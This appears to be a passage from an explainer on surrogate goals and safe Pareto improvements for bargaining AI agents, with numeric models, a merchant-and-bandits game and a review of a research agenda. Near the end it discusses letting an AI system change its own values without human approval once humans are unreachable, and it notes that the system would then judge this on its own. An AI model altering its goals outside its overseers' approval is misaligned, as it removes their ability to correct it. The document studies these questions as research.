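Only the extra spending puts an agent at a disadvantage, since its rival also spends on defence. In the earlier spending model, an agent's total spending barely rose when all threats moved to the surrogate goal, but it rose by more than half when only half of them moved. If the rival spends 2% of its resources on defence each period, then after 20 periods the agent with the surrogate goal would be about a quarter of a percent behind if all threats moved, and 21% behind if only half did.

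Baumann expects a target to concede more once it has made itself easier to threaten. These extra concessions leave it further behind its rival than protective spending of the same size, because they also make the rival richer. An agent that gives its rival an extra 1% of its own resources each period has about 69% as much as the rival after 20 periods, which is nearly as bad as spending 2% per period on protection.

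### A steady loss against a rare disaster

A rival that doesn't spend the 2% is still exposed to threats against its original goal. Suppose it has a 3% chance in each period of suffering a failed threat that destroys 90% of its resources. It then loses 2.7% per period on average, and after 20 periods such agents have on average 58% of what they would have had without the threats. An agent that spends 2% per period on protection and loses nothing to failed threats has 67%, so the surrogate goal is worth having. If the chance of a failed threat were only 1%, the average loss would be 0.9% per period, and the surrogate goal would use more resources than it saved.

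Competition may still eliminate agents with surrogate goals even when those agents do better on average. If the chance of a failed threat is 3% per period, 54% of the agents without a surrogate goal get through all 20 periods without one, and each of them ends up 50% richer than the agent that paid for protection. If the largest firms buy up or drive out the rest, the survivors will be firms that took the risk and were lucky. Carried-out threats may also harm bystanders, which a firm will ignore if it considers only its own finances.

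If every competitor spends resources on protecting its surrogate goals, none falls behind the others, although all have less to invest. A regulator or an industry agreement could therefore make surrogate goals easier to adopt. But firms that can agree to avoid destructive conflict might also agree to avoid price wars, which benefit their customers.

### The merchant and the bandits

Principals may also make the opposite mistake of defending themselves too little or bargaining too hard once they know that conflict has become harmless. An example with a merchant and some bandits shows how this can undermine an SPI.

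The merchant sends a caravan with $10 worth of goods through a forest. Feeding the caravan costs $1. If the bandits leave it alone, she makes $9, and they forage and make nothing. An ambush costs the bandits $1 in food because they have no time to forage. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, the struggle ruins $2 worth of goods, the two sides split the rest, and each makes $3. If the caravan resists, the goods are destroyed and both sides are injured, leaving each with −2.

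The two sides consider an SPI in which the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as though they had weapons. If the caravan gives in, no goods are ruined and each side makes $4. If it resists, it keeps everything and the bandits lose the price of their food. A caravan that would have given in to armed bandits also gives in to unarmed ones, so both sides gain.

However, the merchant decides what to tell the caravan, and she knows about the SPI. The table shows the game that she and the bandits' leader play when they choose their instructions, assuming that the bandits always ambush and the caravan always accepts the SPI. It lists the merchant's payoff first.

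| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant tells the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant tells the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant does. They get 4 instead of 3 if the caravan doesn't resist, and −1 instead of −2 if it does. Since they will come unarmed, the merchant does better by telling the caravan to resist, which gives her 9 instead of 4. The only equilibrium is therefore for the caravan to resist and the bandits to use the SPI. This leaves the bandits with −1, although they got 3 before SPIs were known. The caravan hasn't broken the agreement, because it would have resisted armed bandits as well.

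If the bandits can make $1 by farming, they will give up robbery, which is good for everyone else. But suppose they are rangers who keep the forest free of monsters in return for a share of the goods. If they leave to farm, the merchant would lose $1 by sending a caravan, so she stays at home. Without the SPI, the two sides could have settled on an arrangement that gave them $3 each. Once the SPI is available, that arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, and the merchant makes nothing while the rangers make $1.

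The merchant doesn't have to plan any of this. She may come to prefer tougher caravan leaders without noticing why. If there are many merchants and many groups of bandits, and the most profitable strategies spread, the SPI spreads first and resistance follows.

Repeated dealings can prevent this if the bandits reliably go back to using weapons once a caravan has resisted. The merchant then gains $5 by resisting once but loses $1 on every later caravan, so she loses money overall by resisting if she expects to send more than five later caravans. Bandits who can visibly commit before the merchant decides can more simply refuse the SPI and come armed. The merchant then tells the caravan to give in, and the bandits make $3 as before, so the SPI goes unused even though it is available.

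### Leaving the decision to someone with a stake in it

The merchant's instructions undermine the SPI because she chooses them according to her original goals. Suppose she instead hands her whole business to an agent that values an unarmed ambush the same as an armed one, at 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. This agent tells the caravan to give in, the bandits come unarmed, and both sides actually make $4.

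The problem therefore fades when the modified agent makes all later decisions, as it would if an AI system changed its own goals immediately. The problem remains if the merchant keeps running the business for years before handing it over, because she can use those years to hire tougher caravan leaders.

The modified agent brings back some protective spending. It values a safe journey at 9 and an unarmed ambush at 3, so it would pay up to $6 to prevent the ambush, although preventing it is worth only $5 to the merchant. The merchant would have paid the same $6 to prevent an armed ambush, so the agent defends the caravan as she used to. It is willing to overspend by up to $1 because of the same false values that stop it from bargaining too hard.

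For a single dispute, the principals can hire lawyers and agree to pay them only according to the payoffs in the substitute game. If a client then asks the lawyer never to give in, the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore the request.

The client might still choose a more aggressive lawyer than usual. This may not matter much for people who always use the same lawyer or can't tell which ones are aggressive, though people may be better at choosing aggressive lawyers than they realise. It will probably matter more with AI representatives, because a developer could run a thousand practice negotiations with several versions of an agent and deploy the most aggressive one.

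### Keeping demands the same

The caravan's promise to treat armed and unarmed bandits alike was too weak to protect the bandits. A stronger promise would be to act as the caravan would if bandits always came armed, even when they come unarmed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda distinguishes two conditions of this kind.

An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before making them, that the other side would not take part. Both conditions also require that the SPI itself not change the agent's demands.

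In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, so it satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't take part, so it violates foreknowledge independence. The same is true of the merchant who tells her caravan to resist everyone. Her instructions don't depend on whether the bandits use the SPI, but she would have told the caravan to give in if she had known they would come armed.

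Participation independence gives a counterpart a reason to accept an offered SPI, because accepting leaves its bargaining position no worse than refusing. In the merchant's game, bandits facing a caravan that will resist lose 1 if they accept and 2 if they refuse. Participation independence doesn't guarantee that they are at least as well off as they were before SPIs existed.

Foreknowledge independence would protect them, but the Center finds it less clear why a counterpart should insist on it. One advantage is that an agent's demands don't become riskier when it meets agents that won't use SPIs. If an agent that won't use SPIs demands 45%, a demand of 50% leaves room for a deal, but a demand of 60% brings the total to 105% and leads to a real conflict.

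It is also the harder condition to meet. Once SPIs are common, nobody may know how a firm would have bargained without them, since its staff, contracts and past disputes might all have been different. The same is true of defences, since a firm that employs fewer lawyers because it expects harmless threats can't easily prove how many it would otherwise have employed.

### When each side prefers to take part

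An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone uses it, but each agent still has to choose to use it. The Center's agenda lists three reasons an agent might hesitate. Other agents that use the SPI may bargain harder, agents that don't use it may bargain harder against those that do, and the parties may insist on different SPIs.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives conditions under which none of these stops an agent from taking part. In its example, two AI assistants each submit a program to choose one of three meeting slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If each assistant believes that the other will probably give in to a program that never changes its demand,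 both submit such programs and the meeting never happens.

The paper shows that each assistant does at least as well, by its own estimate, with a renegotiation program, which follows its original strategy and looks for an improvement only if the result is bad for both. The argument goes as follows:

1. The assistant takes the program it was going to submit and makes it the default part of a renegotiation program.
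2. If the other program doesn't agree to the same improvement, the assistant's program acts on its default. The result is the same as before, provided that the other program doesn't punish renegotiation.
3. If the other program does agree, the assistant gets at least as much as before.

This result holds even if the assistants are wrong about each other. But it shows only that renegotiating is no worse in expectation, so the paper also assumes that agents renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

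The assistants could still disagree about which improvement to make. In the paper's solution, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose one of the best outcomes in the overlap. An assistant can therefore accept the third slot as a fallback without giving up its chance at its favourite.

Under further assumptions, every player prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in an efficient outcome, which is one where no player can do better without another doing worse. For the assistants this payoff is 1, which is what each would get by letting the other choose. The guarantee is modest, but it rules out the 0 they would get if they didn't meet, and in a more serious conflict it could rule out a catastrophe.

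### What the agents have to believe

The result depends on beliefs that are hard to check. Each agent must be certain that others won't respond worse to a program because it allows renegotiation, and that they won't bargain harder because the program includes a fallback.

A guaranteed fallback could easily encourage hard bargaining. Without one, an assistant that holds out for its favourite slot gets 3 if the other gives in and 0 otherwise, while conceding gives it 1. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other gives in is above one third. With the third slot as a guaranteed fallback, holding out gives at least 1, so the assistant never has a reason to concede. Two assistants that reason this way will always meet in the third slot, for a total payoff of 2, whereas the total would have been 4 if either had conceded.

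The Center proposes making the offer conditional, so that an agent loses the fallback if it bargains harder to take advantage of it.

The agenda also describes an objection to this answer. Agents may base their demands on rough information, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all, because they fear being exploited if they respond to finer details. An agent that never uses SPIs could then bargain harder against everyone who does. Suppose an SPI saves its user $60 in each dispute with another user, but non-users extract an extra $40 from anyone known to use SPIs. Using SPIs is worthwhile only if more than 40% of counterparts also use them, so early adopters could lose money even if everyone would gain from general adoption.

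The paper's setting is also idealised, in that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. When payoffs are private and the parties meet repeatedly, an agent might refuse an SPI that would benefit it, hoping to seem hard to satisfy and get a better offer next time. The order in which the sides commit could also matter, as the example of the bandits who publicly refuse the SPI shows. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when one side commits first, but it has yet to check this.

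### Better than what?

Even if both sides would gain from an SPI compared with their default strategies, one of them may prefer a third option. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs, and the Center's agenda summarises the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory compares representatives that play the substitute game with representatives that play the original one, so it doesn't show that the substitute game is better than every other instruction a principal could give.

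In the merchant's game, the SPI raises her payoff from 3 to 4 if the caravan gives in, but telling the caravan to resist unarmed bandits gives her 9. Similarly, adopting a surrogate goal reduces a firm's average loss per threat from $220 to $160, but the firm could avoid the loss entirely by deploying an agent that was certain to refuse threats, if its rival would stop threatening such an agent.

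Renegotiation programs are one attempt to close the gap, using an improvement that works on any strategy. If the firm prefers an agent that refuses every threat, it can use that agent as the default and add renegotiation for the cases where refusal leads to harm.

Another option is to divide the decision into stages, with the principal adopting the surrogate goal before considering other commitments. An agent that already minds burned money would then count the burning as a loss when deciding whether to commit to refusing threats. It might still make the commitment, but only if an agent facing real advertisements would have done the same.

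### What this means for AI developers

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because developers or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. It therefore plans to ask AI companies for inexpensive steps that keep the option open, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data. Its advice rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, and there is little experimental evidence so far.

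The agenda says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. This matters more if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, because an agent with nothing at stake in a threat has less reason to keep its demands moderate. But an agent that adopts a surrogate goal early also starts protecting it early. At 2% per period, protecting the goal for ten periods before the first threat would use up about 18% of the agent's resources.

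A dormant surrogate goal would save most of the resources an agent would otherwise spend protecting it, but the agent would then make its early commitments without caring about the surrogate outcome. The same is true of an agent that only changes how it responds to threats. Developers who choose either design need another way to keep the agent's demands from rising, such as fixing those demands before anyone decides whether to use an SPI.

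Rules against value change could also prevent AI systems from adopting surrogate goals. A developer worried about misalignment might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The Center points out that if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving systems could never adopt surrogate goals. It suggests an exception that would let a system adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

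That assessment may be optimistic. The system would have to decide on its own whether humans were out of reach, whether the new goal was harmless, and how much weight to give it. A developer could reduce these risks by approving a specific surrogate goal in advance, including its weight and a limit on the resources used to protect it.

The Center wants its planned tests of language models to move from conversations to negotiations between AI agents, and then to simulated environments such as *Welfare Diplomacy*. It warns that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not apply to future ones. Using the results to change a model's behaviour could also do harm, for instance by delaying commitments that would have supported an SPI.

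These tests cover only bargaining, so they could miss an agent that negotiates well but wastes money between disputes. The business simulations suggested earlier could measure this waste, but a developer would have to run them many times to detect a small loss. Suppose an agent's final resources vary between simulations with a standard deviation of 5%. A developer would need about 100 simulations with the surrogate goal and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% loss at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a 0.5% loss would take about 1,600 of each.

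Developers could use the same simulations to test whether an agent bargains harder, by varying what it knows about its counterpart. In the first version, the counterpart uses SPIs. In the second, it doesn't, but the agent learns this only after setting its demands. In the third, the agent knows from the start that the counterpart doesn't use them. An agent that demands 60% in the first two versions and 50% in the third passes the test for participation independence but fails the one for foreknowledge independence.
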